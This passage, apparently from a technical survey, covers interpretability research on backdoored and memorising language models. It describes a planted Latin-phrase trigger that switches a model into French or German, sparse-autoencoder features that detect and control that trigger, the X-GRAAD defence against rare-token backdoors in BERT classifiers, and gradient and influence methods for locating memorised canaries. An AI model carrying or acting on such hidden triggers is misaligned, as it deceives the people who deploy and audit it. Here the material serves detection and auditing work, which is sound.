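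Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to get 84% and attribute the rest to smaller contributions and interactions. The sum may count part of the effect twice, as with attribution scores, because attention in layer 17 can act through the MLP in layer 31.

In the triggered run, the output of the last layer's MLP depends on a signal that attention gathered some 25 layers earlier. The patch shows that this MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French words. The 62% therefore doesn't mean that most of the trigger is stored in the last layer. An experimenter would choose layer 31 based on effect size alone, but would choose the early layers to study where the model distinguishes the real phrase from a scrambled one.

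### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Corrupting a whole position is a crude intervention, because the position holds much more than the trigger's signal. Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

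$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is its strength in this activation, and $b$ is a fixed vector. The dictionaries for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features, nearly all of which have zero strength for any given token.

The team trained separate autoencoders for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They then searched for features that are active on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary pretraining text or requests to translate into the target language. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any switch of language. They gave each feature an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

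A feature with a high F1 score is a good detector. Antoun and colleagues used two interventions on 100 prompts to test whether such features also control the behaviour. In the first, they set the strengths of up to ten candidate features to zero while the model continued a triggered prompt. In the second, they added a feature's direction while the model continued a prompt without the trigger. An automatic language identifier counted how many continuations were French. The table gives results for one autoencoder from each of four places in the 8B model.

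| Autoencoder | Best F1 | French rate before → after removing features | Highest French rate when adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, attention output | 1.00 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Layer 15, MLP output | 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Layer 31, residual stream | 0.32 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.03 |

At layer 15, all three autoencoders contain a near-perfect detector for the trigger, but only the residual-stream features control the behaviour. The earlier patching results suggest this is because the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by that layer, and removing a feature from one component's output doesn't remove what earlier layers wrote there.

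The residual-stream result is the best of four attempts at layer 15. In another attempt, removing features lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but adding one produced French only 4% of the time. In the other two, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations so badly that the trigger stopped working even with no features removed. The evidence that removing features suppresses the trigger is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding them imitates it.

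Antoun and colleagues also ranked the features with a gradient method, but the ranking disagreed with the interventions. For each feature at the last position, they multiplied the activation by the gradient of an output metric, $M$, to estimate how much $M$ would fall if they removed the feature. $M$ was the summed logits of up to 20 French tokens minus the summed logits of six English ones. They called a candidate a "driver" if its score was among the 20 largest in absolute value on at least half of 50 triggered prompts. Across the layers of the 1B and 8B models, 105 of 130 candidates qualified.

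All three candidates at layer 31 were among them. Two were in the top 20 on 92% of prompts and the third on 68%. Yet removing all three raised the French rate slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77, instead of lowering it, and adding any of them gave a rate of at most 0.03.

The test for a driver was easy to pass. These autoencoders were trained with a target average of one active feature per token, and an inactive feature always scores zero. If an autoencoder came close to that target, almost any feature active on the trigger would reach the top 20. The metric was also unbalanced because it used 20 French tokens and six English ones. A feature that raised every logit by 1 would raise $M$ by 14 without changing any probability. Kulumba and colleagues avoided this by using averages.

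Even a sound ranking of features would not show how large their effects are. A feature can have one of the highest scores in its layer and still contribute too little for its removal to change the output language. If $D$ is 5.5 and removing a feature lowers it to 4.5, the gradient correctly gives the feature a positive score, but the model still writes French.

By the end of layer 31, the model has also largely settled on French words. The best detector at that layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity in the test data was on the trigger, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. Antoun and colleagues describe such features as signs that the model has already chosen a language.

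Corrupting the last position at layer 31 can stop the trigger because it replaces all 4,096 numbers in the vector, including everything that favours French. It also replaces what the model needs to continue the text sensibly, and Kulumba and colleagues found that the output could turn into nonsense. Removing the three features does not stop the trigger because it takes away only three directions, and the rest of the vector still favours French.

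At layer 15 a few directions seem to carry most of the signal. Removing the best feature there lowered the French rate by 0.67, while removing all the candidates lowered it by 0.79. The corruption test shows that the signal passes through a position, but not how much of the vector there carries it.

An auditor would usually not know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without it. At layer 15, adding one feature from these autoencoders still made the model produce French 91% of the time, and adding another made it produce German 93% of the time. But with these autoencoders in place, the real triggers worked on only 16% of French prompts and no German ones, so the team could not test whether the same features carry the trigger's signal. The features may only represent a language, and an auditor could find such features in a model with no trigger.

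### Other triggers and other models

All three studies come from the same research group and use the same model family. Lasnier and colleagues covered all three sizes, Antoun and colleagues the two smaller ones, and Kulumba and colleagues only the 8B model. Training autoencoders on the 24B model did not work reliably. The layer numbers may well differ in other models. Antoun and colleagues expect other models to share only the broad division into detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and producing the output.

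The behaviour is also unusually simple. The models already write French regularly, so the trigger only has to start it. A trigger for harmful output might have to overcome safety training first. A trigger added by fine-tuning, after pretraining, might also take a different route through the model.

Kulumba and colleagues left out the German trigger because its patching curves were too noisy to interpret. German made up less than 1% of the training data. In the layer 15 residual-stream autoencoder from the table, removing features cut the German rate from 0.92 to 0, but adding them never produced German.

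Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited German. But adding a feature from an autoencoder trained without the trigger produced German 93% of the time, so the model can switch to German when given the right direction. The features chosen for detecting the trigger may not have included that direction. A single feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger in that layer 15 autoencoder, so it may register that a trigger is present without specifying a language.

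### Finding the trigger word

Gradients can also help a defender find an unknown trigger in the input. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) present X-GRAAD, a method for doing this. They tested it on text classifiers such as BERT, in which attackers had planted rare strings like "cf" and "tq". Adding one of these strings to a film review makes the classifier label it negative, regardless of its content.

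X-GRAAD scores each token by multiplying two factors. The first is the total attention the token receives from all tokens in the text, averaged over every head and layer, minus the average for the text. The second is the gradient norm at the token's embedding, divided by the average norm. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average attention received is also 1. A token that receives attention of 3 and has five times the average gradient norm scores (3 − 1) × 5 = 10. A token that receives 0.9 and has 0.8 times the average norm scores (0.9 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.08.

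If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in the suspicious word and runs the classifier again. For BERT, the threshold is the score that 95% of clean validation texts fall below. In a review containing "a lead actress who is tq out of her depth", "tq" stood out clearly from the other words.

In BERT, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. Fine-tuning on clean data, one of the alternatives, left it between 82% and 100%. The defence was weaker in DeBERTa, a related model, where one attack on a news classifier still succeeded 48.5% of the time. It was also weaker in ALBERT, whose layers share the same weights and which needed a threshold so low that about a third of clean texts would exceed it. In one test on film reviews, ALBERT's accuracy on clean text was 81.5% with this defence,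 compared with at least 91% with the others.

The method still worked when the trigger had several words. When Das and colleagues planted "james bond" as a trigger, "bond" had the dominant score, and when they planted "a crimson echo", "crimson" did. The classifiers seem to have learned to rely mainly on one word of each phrase. For "the silver quill", the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.2%.

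The Gaperon trigger may be harder to spot this way. Kulumba and colleagues believe that the model combines all three Latin words, so the gradient could be spread over nine tokens with no clear peak. But if the model needs every word, damaging any one of them might stop the switch. Nobody has yet reported testing this. Either way, X-GRAAD would find only the word, not the layer where it takes effect, because it averages attention over all layers and takes gradients only at the embeddings.

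## Gradients of weights: finding the layers that learned a canary

To find out where a model learned a training canary, experimenters turn from activation gradients to weight gradients.

Suppose a model has trained on "The locker code is qivrat", and $L$ is its loss on "qiv" after "The locker code is". If $W_\ell$ is a weight matrix in layer $\ell$, the weight gradient is a matrix of the same shape that contains the slope for each weight:

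$$G_\ell = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_\ell}$$

The experimenter usually reduces this matrix to one number, such as its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and plots that number for each layer.

### Two causes of a large gradient

A linear layer multiplies an incoming activation vector $a$ by its weights to produce the output $s = Wa$. Let $\delta$ be the backward error, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of $s$. At one token position, the chain rule gives

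$$G = \delta\, a^\top \qquad\qquad \|G\| = \|\delta\|\,\|a\|$$

At a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activation and the error passed back to its output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) build their method on this product in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The gradient norm can be large because the layer receives a strong input or because the loss is sensitive to the layer's output. For example, an activation of length 5 and an error of length 0.2 give a norm of 1, and so do an activation of length 0.5 and an error of length 2. A large norm from either cause doesn't show that training on the canary changed the layer's weights.

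Layer normalisation gives the vectors entering attention and the first MLP matrix a roughly standard length, so differences between layers in those matrices' gradients come mostly from the error. The second MLP matrix receives the activations of the MLP's neurons, which can vary much more. It therefore helps to plot the sizes of the input and the error separately.

The gradient for a whole prompt is the sum of these products over all positions, because the error on "qiv" also flows back through attention to "locker" and "code". Products from different positions can reinforce or cancel one another, so the total can be small even when individual products are large.

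### Why a memorised canary has almost no gradient

The backward pass starts at the logits, where the error for each token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the correct token. If "qiv" is correct, "bex" is the only alternative, and each has a probability of 0.5, the errors are −0.5 for "qiv" and 0.5 for "bex". If "qiv" has a probability of 0.99, they are −0.01 and 0.01, a fiftieth of the size. The backward pass multiplies these errors by the derivatives inside the network, so if those derivatives stay the same, the gradient in every layer also shrinks fiftyfold.

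A canary that the model has learned perfectly tends to have smaller loss gradients than a control canary it has never seen. The loss gradient shows which weights would change with further training on the canary, and that training would change little once the model has learned it.

Dividing each layer's norm by the total over all layers removes the common factor, but only when the loss covers a single predicted token. Suppose the model gives "qiv" a probability of 0.9 and "rat" a probability of 0.99. With two possible tokens at each step, the error on "qiv" is ten times as large, so the gradient of the combined loss comes mostly from "qiv". In a longer canary, the gradient comes mostly from the tokens the model has learned least well. Computing a separate gradient for each token avoids this.

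Another remedy is to differentiate the logit difference between "qiv" and "bex" instead of the loss. The starting errors are then always 1 and −1, however confident the model is. The gradient shows which weights the model's preference for "qiv" is most sensitive to now, though training may still have stored the information elsewhere.

### Objectives for forgetting

Some researchers ask instead which weights they would have to change to make the model forget a text. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* uses a contrastive objective, which in simplified form is

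$$C(\theta) = -L_{\text{memorised}}(\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. Minimising $C$ raises the loss on the memorised text. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on other texts have moved from the original ones, and so penalises general damage.

This objective does not by itself solve the problem of vanishing gradients. At the original weights the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero. The first gradient of $C$ is therefore the ordinary loss gradient with its sign reversed, and it is just as small. As expected, the paper's maps for the two objectives look alike. The second term matters only after the weights start to move. By then the model is less certain of the text, so the loss gradients have grown too.

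### Comparing matrices of different sizes

A matrix with more weights usually has a larger gradient norm. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP matrix in a layer has about 2.4 million weights, while the value matrix of one attention head has about 49,000. If the slopes are typically the same size in both, the MLP matrix's norm is still about seven times as large, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights. Dividing each norm by the square root of its matrix's number of weights gives the typical slope per weight.

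For a very small training step, updating a matrix lowers the loss in proportion to the square of its gradient's undivided norm, so this norm shows how much the matrix as a whole could contribute. The divided norm shows how concentrated the effect is. Most transformers repeat the same matrix shapes in every layer, so the choice of norm rarely changes the order of the layers, but it can affect whether attention or the MLPs seem more important.

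### Mislabelled images

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the common belief that networks memorise unusual examples in their last few layers. They trained image classifiers after changing 10% of the labels to random wrong ones. Like a canary, a wrong label can't be worked out from general patterns, so the network has to memorise it.

An analysis called gradient accounting measured the gradient norm from the correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately in each layer, divided by the square root of the layer's number of weights. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much as the other nine tenths. The two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

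Maini and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between learning the two groups, but part of it may be arithmetic. They note that the total gradient was much smaller than either of its two parts. If the total in a layer is close to zero, the two parts must be almost equal in size and opposite in direction, so the same balance could appear in every layer, regardless of where the network stored the wrong labels.

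Two other experiments changed the weights directly. One was layer rewinding, which replaced one layer's weights in a fully trained network with those from earlier in training. Until epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the networks gave the assigned wrong label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet rewinding a final layer to a point before then had little effect on the finished network's recall of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures, and they were mostly the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled images.

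In layer retraining, the team reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer was not retrained on those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce the wrong labels. However, a failure to recover these labels does not prove that the reset layer had stored them. When one layer of a digit classifier was retrained, for example, the network recovered more than 70% of the wrong labels partway through and then lost most of them.

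The memory was more concentrated at the level of neurons. Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons or channels whose removal would most increase the loss on one image without harming performance on the others. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over several layers.

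This is good evidence that no single layer does the memorising in those networks, but weaker evidence that the same is true for one canary in a language model. Ten per cent of a typical image dataset is thousands of wrong labels, and storing them probably takes up more of a network than storing one six-letter code.

### Memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* applied weight gradients to text in 2024. The team gave GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from its training data. The memorised set was the 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The comparison set was 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

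For 50 paragraphs of each kind, the team computed the loss gradient on the second half of the paragraph and took the largest gradient value in each component of each layer. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as the formula above predicts, but a greater share of them was in the lower layers. The abstract's description of their gradients as "larger in lower model layers" is best read as referring to that share. The pattern changed gradually as the number of correctly reproduced tokens rose from under 10 to 50, so it does not depend on the team's cutoff between the two sets.

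The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, the head that attends to rare tokens, stood out in the maps. When the team ranked the tokens of each paragraph by how common they were, the head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with the ranking. Rare words also had large effects on recall. In a paragraph inviting readers to subscribe to a newsletter, replacing the word "email" in the prompt with a random token cut the correct continuation by 45 tokens, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. The team suggests that the model may recognise a paragraph by its rare words. However, activation patching in the same paper pointed to different components.

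This head may have a large gradient for "qivrat" simply because the string is rare, so a canary experiment would need equally rare control canaries.

The team then tested the map by making the model unlearn the memorised text. They took ten training steps on the contrastive objective, updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed the text at least as well as updating every weight, and it changed the model's output on other texts less. Updating a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

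As with the attention heads for the Latin trigger, a random set is a lenient comparison, and high-gradient weights from an unrelated text would be a better one. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* also found that much of the memory survives this kind of unlearning. The study tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, starting the passage at a different point or replacing a word with a similar one. After unlearning by two gradient-based methods, including the sparse method above, the original prompts still recovered 22% of the passages in full, and the variants recovered 56%.

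### Planted text and a control model

GPT-Neo's memorised and unmemorised paragraphs also differed in content. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* removes this difference by planting text. Huang, Yang and Potts continued training two copies of Pythia models, whose training data is public, from the same checkpoint. Both copies saw almost the same data, but one also saw planted passages, some with their tokens shuffled, while the other served as the control.

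To see how recall depends on the prompt, they replaced the residual stream at one prompt position and layer with values from random text. The model still predicted some of the memorised tokens whichever position and layer they replaced. These tokens depended on nearby text, as when a closing bracket follows an opening one. The control copy, which was not trained on the passages, also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. Recall of a memorised passage is therefore partly ordinary prediction, and there is no reason to expect all of its tokens to depend on the same part of the model.

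They then moved activations from the trained copy into the control copy of the 160-million-parameter model. Patching one layer could make the control copy produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four.

A variation on this experiment separated the effect of an MLP's input from that of its weights. In one condition, the control copy received the trained copy's input to an MLP but processed it with its own MLP weights. In another, it received the trained MLP's output. If the memorised token appeared in 10% of cases with neither replacement, 40% with the trained input and 50% with the trained output, the control weights would produce (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 75%, of the increase seen with the trained output.

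The actual figure was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, so weights never trained on the passage could produce much of the same effect. It was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. These layers had changed most in function and probably stored some of the text. This better-controlled comparison supports the earlier evidence for low layers. But even in these layers, the control weights could produce part of the effect, so the memory was hard to isolate for a single token, let alone a whole passage.

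### Evidence for the upper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They studied six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In one layer at a time, they made each token attend only to itself in every attention head, so the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens. They then measured how well the model reproduced memorised text and performed on standard benchmarks.

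Bypassing attention in many of the later layers of GPT-Neo 1.3B (24 layers), particularly the last quarter, greatly reduced memorisation and hardly affected benchmark scores. Bypassing it in early layers also eliminated nearly all the memorised text, but benchmark scores fell to chance. Bypassing the later layers had a weaker effect in larger models.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, but they found only that recall depends on these layers more than benchmark performance does. The early layers might also store much of the text, but this method could not detect it, because a model that has stopped producing coherent language cannot recite anything.

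Exact recall is also easy to disrupt. If a bypass left each of 50 tokens with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole continuation would be right only 36% of the time. The same damage would reduce accuracy much less on a benchmark question that depends on one choice. Menta and colleagues also counted the individual tokens that matched, but this only partly solves the problem, because one wrong token changes the context for all the later ones.

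*Guess or Recall?* tries to reconcile the two sets of results by dividing memorised text into two kinds. It classes continuations as guessed if they are largely predictable from the prompt, for example because they repeat it or continue a number sequence, and the rest as recalled. The team trained small image-recognition networks on the attention patterns of three Pythia models to distinguish guessed, recalled and unmemorised texts. The networks achieved an F1 score of at least 0.89 for every class, while the lowest score with an older four-class scheme was 0.65.

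The team then examined the attention patterns the networks had relied on. In Pythia 12B, the patterns for guessed texts were most distinctive in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6. Those for recalled texts were most distinctive in the highest layers, where tokens attended to their close neighbours. The team also found that 54% of the memorised samples in the GPT-Neo 125M study were pieces of computer code, which are easier to guess because of their strict syntax. On this account, the low-layer gradients reflect guessing, while the effect of bypassing upper layers reflects recall.

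### Whether the studies measure the same thing

On this account, a random canary's influence should appear in the upper layers, because the canary cannot be guessed from its prompt. The planted-text experiment conflicts with that prediction. Its passages were new to the model, and the analysis left out tokens that the control copy could predict, yet the weights of low layers had changed most in function.

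The four language-model studies differ in what they measured and in the size of the models.

| Study | Measurement | Models | Layers it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* | Slope of the loss for each weight | GPT-Neo 125M | Lower |
| *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* | Effect of replacing trained weights with control weights | Pythia 160M | 1, 3 and 4 |
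| Menta and colleagues | Effect of bypassing attention | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 1.3B–12B | Upper |
| *Guess or Recall?* | Attention patterns that distinguish kinds of text | Pythia, 2.8B–12B | Lower for guessed text, upper for recalled text |

These results are compatible. The weights that changed when the model learned a canary could be in lower layers, while upper layers bring the information to the position where the model produces it. Bypassing attention in an upper layer would then stop recall without changing the stored information. The Latin trigger showed a similar division between lower and upper layers.

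The difference in model size is another possible explanation. The direct evidence for low layers comes from two small 12-layer models, and the evidence for upper layers comes from models at least eight times as large. None of these studies applied both kinds of measurement to the same text in the same model.

The attention patterns in *Guess or Recall?* are also indirect evidence. If a layer were essential for recall but had the same attention pattern for every kind of text, the classifier would not use it. Both this method and the bypass experiment leave out the MLPs, so they could miss a canary if MLPs store much of it.

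### Gradients as a measure of training influence

Weight gradients can also link a model's output to particular training examples. If the model takes one small training step on a text $x$ with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by $-\eta\,G(x)$. To first order, the loss on another text $x'$ then falls by $\eta\,G(x) \cdot G(x')$, the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. A method called TracIn adds up this quantity over saved checkpoints $c$:

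$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x, x') = \sum_c \eta_c \sum_\ell G_\ell^{(c)}(x) \cdot G_\ell^{(c)}(x')$$

The inner sum runs over layers, so each layer has its own share of the influence. Unlike the scores for what each layer writes to the residual stream, these shares add up to the total without double counting. The sum over checkpoints matters for canaries because it includes checkpoints from before the model had learned "qivrat", when the gradients were still large.

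For one position in a linear layer, the dot product of the two texts' weight gradients is $(\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$, where $a$ and $a'$ are the layer's input activations and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to its output. A training text therefore has a large influence through a layer only if both the input activations and the output gradients are similar for the two texts.

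Influence functions, a related method, estimate how the trained weights would change if one text counted slightly more in training, taking the rest of the training data into account. Grosse and colleagues applied them to the MLPs of models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers on average. The most influential texts tended to share wording with the model's output in the lower and upper layers, and more abstract themes in the middle layers. Since a canary is defined by its exact wording, its influence might be strongest in the lower and upper layers, but Grosse and colleagues did not test canaries.

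### The first layers or the last

Calculating influence for every weight takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only some layers, and they disagree about which. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued against the usual choice of the last layer. Almost every training example changes that layer's weights, but the changes conflict and largely cancel, so each example can appear influential even though the weights hardly move overall.

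They showed this with biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. A small news classifier had 102 biases among the 21,222 parameters outside its vocabulary table. During training, the biases received slightly more total gradient than all the other parameters combined, but moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out improved the influence scores.

Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the vocabulary table, where each text changes only the rows for its own tokens. To test this, they removed the training examples that a method scored as most helpful for a prediction, retrained the model and measured how much the prediction worsened. For a BERT model that detects toxic comments, removing 10 to 100 examples chosen using the vocabulary table lowered the score for the correct class by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.013 for examples chosen using the last layer. They limit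 their criticism of the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

A score computed from the vocabulary table's gradients could pick out the canary by matching words, much as a text search would. If "qivrat" appears in both the training sentence and the test text, the gradients of its rows can match, while most other training texts have no gradient in those rows. This could happen even if the model had stored the association with the locker in another layer.

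Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested layer choice in four models, from RoBERTa-Large to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, used influence scores to remove the least helpful 30% of the training examples, and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a group of layers had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. They also constructed a case in which including weights with extreme cancellation makes it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one.

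In Mistral and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, attention layers in the first half of the network usually gave the best results. In RoBERTa-Large the best single result came from the last quarter, and in Llama-3.2 1B no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. The final classification layer generally did badly, as Yeh and colleagues had found.

Even that result depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. Researchers normally average a training example's influence over all the test examples, so a few very large values can dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead had each test example vote for the training examples that seemed most harmful to it. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first, because averaging had hidden useful information in that layer's gradients.

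The dispute is about which layers' gradients best identify influential or harmful examples, not about where a model stores what it learned from them. An experimenter who plants a canary can use the layer-by-layer ranking described earlier to check how highly the canary's training sentence ranks among matched controls by its influence on the prompt "The locker code is". A high rank at layer 12 would mean that training on the sentence pushed layer 12 in a direction that helps produce "qivrat", but other layers could also have learned the code.

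## Tests in which the right location is known

Studies of memorised text disagree about which layers store it, and trying more attribution methods would not settle the question. If two methods assign a memorised sentence to layer 3, they may agree because layer 3 stores the sentence, or because both respond to something else about that layer, such as an attention head that favours rare words. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes checking one attribution method against another as circular. When the first method supplies the "correct" location, the test measures only how well the two agree.

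For an input canary, an experimenter can patch an activation and measure the effect. A training canary is harder to check, because removing weights shows which weights recall depends on, and these may not be the weights where training stored the canary. The experimenter can therefore choose the location in advance by letting the canary change only certain weights during training, then test whether the method finds them.

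### Confining a canary to chosen weights

The simplest way to do this is to freeze every other weight, but then the rest of the model cannot learn anything either. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, offer a more flexible way, in which each training text has its own rule about which parts of the network it may update. The model runs forward as usual, and the rule applies only in the backward pass. If $v$ is a value inside the network and $\tilde g_v$ is its gradient, then

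$$\tilde g_v = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\tilde g_u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. With every $\alpha$ set to 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks the gradient along that path, so the text cannot change the weights behind it.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except the first. After training, the output vector for "California" was more closely aligned with that entry than any other token's output vector was. Adding a number to the entry also made the model write about California.

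However, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" ranked close behind "California", although the experimenters had not routed them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that once training on the routed tokens has produced a useful feature in one place, the model also uses it to predict related tokens, and so is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. In a canary experiment, a region reserved for "qivrat" might come to handle the whole sentence template. Control canaries with the same template would then depend on that region too.

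### Finding injected neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods on sentences they had placed in known neurons. Each MLP neuron has an output vector, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. The team chose 0.1% or 1% of these vectors at random from all layers and fine-tuned only those vectors on one sentence until its loss was below 0.05, using a separate copy of the model for each sentence. The 156 sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.

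Each method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Its score was recall, the percentage of the injected neurons that it selected.

The zero-out method switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the sentence rises. The activations method multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. The third method, integrated gradients, uses a baseline in which all of a layer's activations are zero.

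The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Slimming gives every neuron a multiplier $m_i$ and adjusts the multipliers to minimise

$$L(m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $L(m)$ is the loss on the memorised text and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons that the text can do without end up with multipliers near zero. Hard Concrete is similar but pushes each multiplier towards either 0 or 1, which better matches a test that switches neurons on or off.

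The table gives recall when the team injected 0.1% of the neurons and each method named 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
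| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In GPT-2 Small, about 37 neurons held the sentence, and integrated gradients found around 20 of them by selecting three per layer. In GPT-2 XL, it found only one in seven. When the sentence occupied 1% of the neurons, recall fell to 20.5% in GPT-2 Small and 4.3% in GPT-2 XL. Chang and colleagues suggest that information is easier to find when it is more concentrated. They also acknowledge that some of the fine-tuned neurons may contribute nothing to the memory, in which case correctly leaving them out lowers a method's recall. This is more likely when the sentence has more neurons than it needs.

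Chang and colleagues rank Hard Concrete first, followed by Slimming, then zero-out and integrated gradients, with activations last, although activations beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models in the table. The lead of the two pruning methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, is much clearer. Chang and colleagues attribute it to these methods evaluating many neurons together, while the others score each one separately. The pruning methods also depend on gradients, because gradient descent sets their multipliers. Gradients therefore seem more useful in a search that recomputes them as neurons drop out than for ranking neurons once.

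The benchmark barely tests whether a method can find the right layer, because every layer held roughly the same share of injected neurons and each method had to select the same share of neurons from every layer. A method could therefore do well even if its scores were not comparable between layers. When Chang and colleagues instead let the methods select the highest-scoring neurons from the whole network, recall was lower overall. This suggests that the scores are harder to compare between layers than within one, which is a problem for a layer profile.

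### Deleting memorised text

The second benchmark uses text that the models memorised in ordinary pretraining, so nobody knows which neurons store it. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method had identified for one text, then checked whether the model forgot that text and still remembered the others. This measures which neurons are necessary for recall. They used 505 texts for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including famous quotations, poems and software licences.

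In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected with Hard Concrete lowered token accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and 14.7 points on the other memorised texts. Integrated gradients led to smaller drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method cannot separate these texts or the model uses the same neurons for all of them. Removing the neurons for one canary could well harm the model's memory of other canaries that share its template.

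In another experiment on GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove, either from across 47 layers or from a single layer. Removing neurons across many layers erased more of the target text than removing them from any single layer except layer 1, where removal also caused large losses on the other memorised texts. They conclude that the memory is spread over many layers. The comparison somewhat favours this conclusion, because choosing 300 neurons from one layer means including many lower-ranked neurons that may matter little. But if one layer had held nearly all of the memory, removing its top neurons should still have worked best.

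### Finding two known layers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a test in which they controlled which layers could memorise wrong labels. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models (BERT, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo 125M) on two classification tasks at once. The first task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, could change every layer. The second had random wrong labels on 15% of its examples, which the model had to memorise, and it could change only layers 1 and 2, layers 6 and 7, or layers 11 and 12. They repeated this with eleven different second tasks, two of which they used to choose settings for the gradient method.

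The gradient method reverses the sign of the loss on the mislabelled examples, computes the weight gradients, and sums their absolute values in each layer. Dankers and Titov call these gradients "forgetting gradients". Apart from the sign, the result is an ordinary weight-gradient profile. They computed it at a checkpoint where the model had only just learned the training set, because the gradients later became too small.

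They compared this profile with three other methods:

- **Layer swapping** replaces layers with those of a model trained on the original labels and counts how many wrong labels the network no longer gives.
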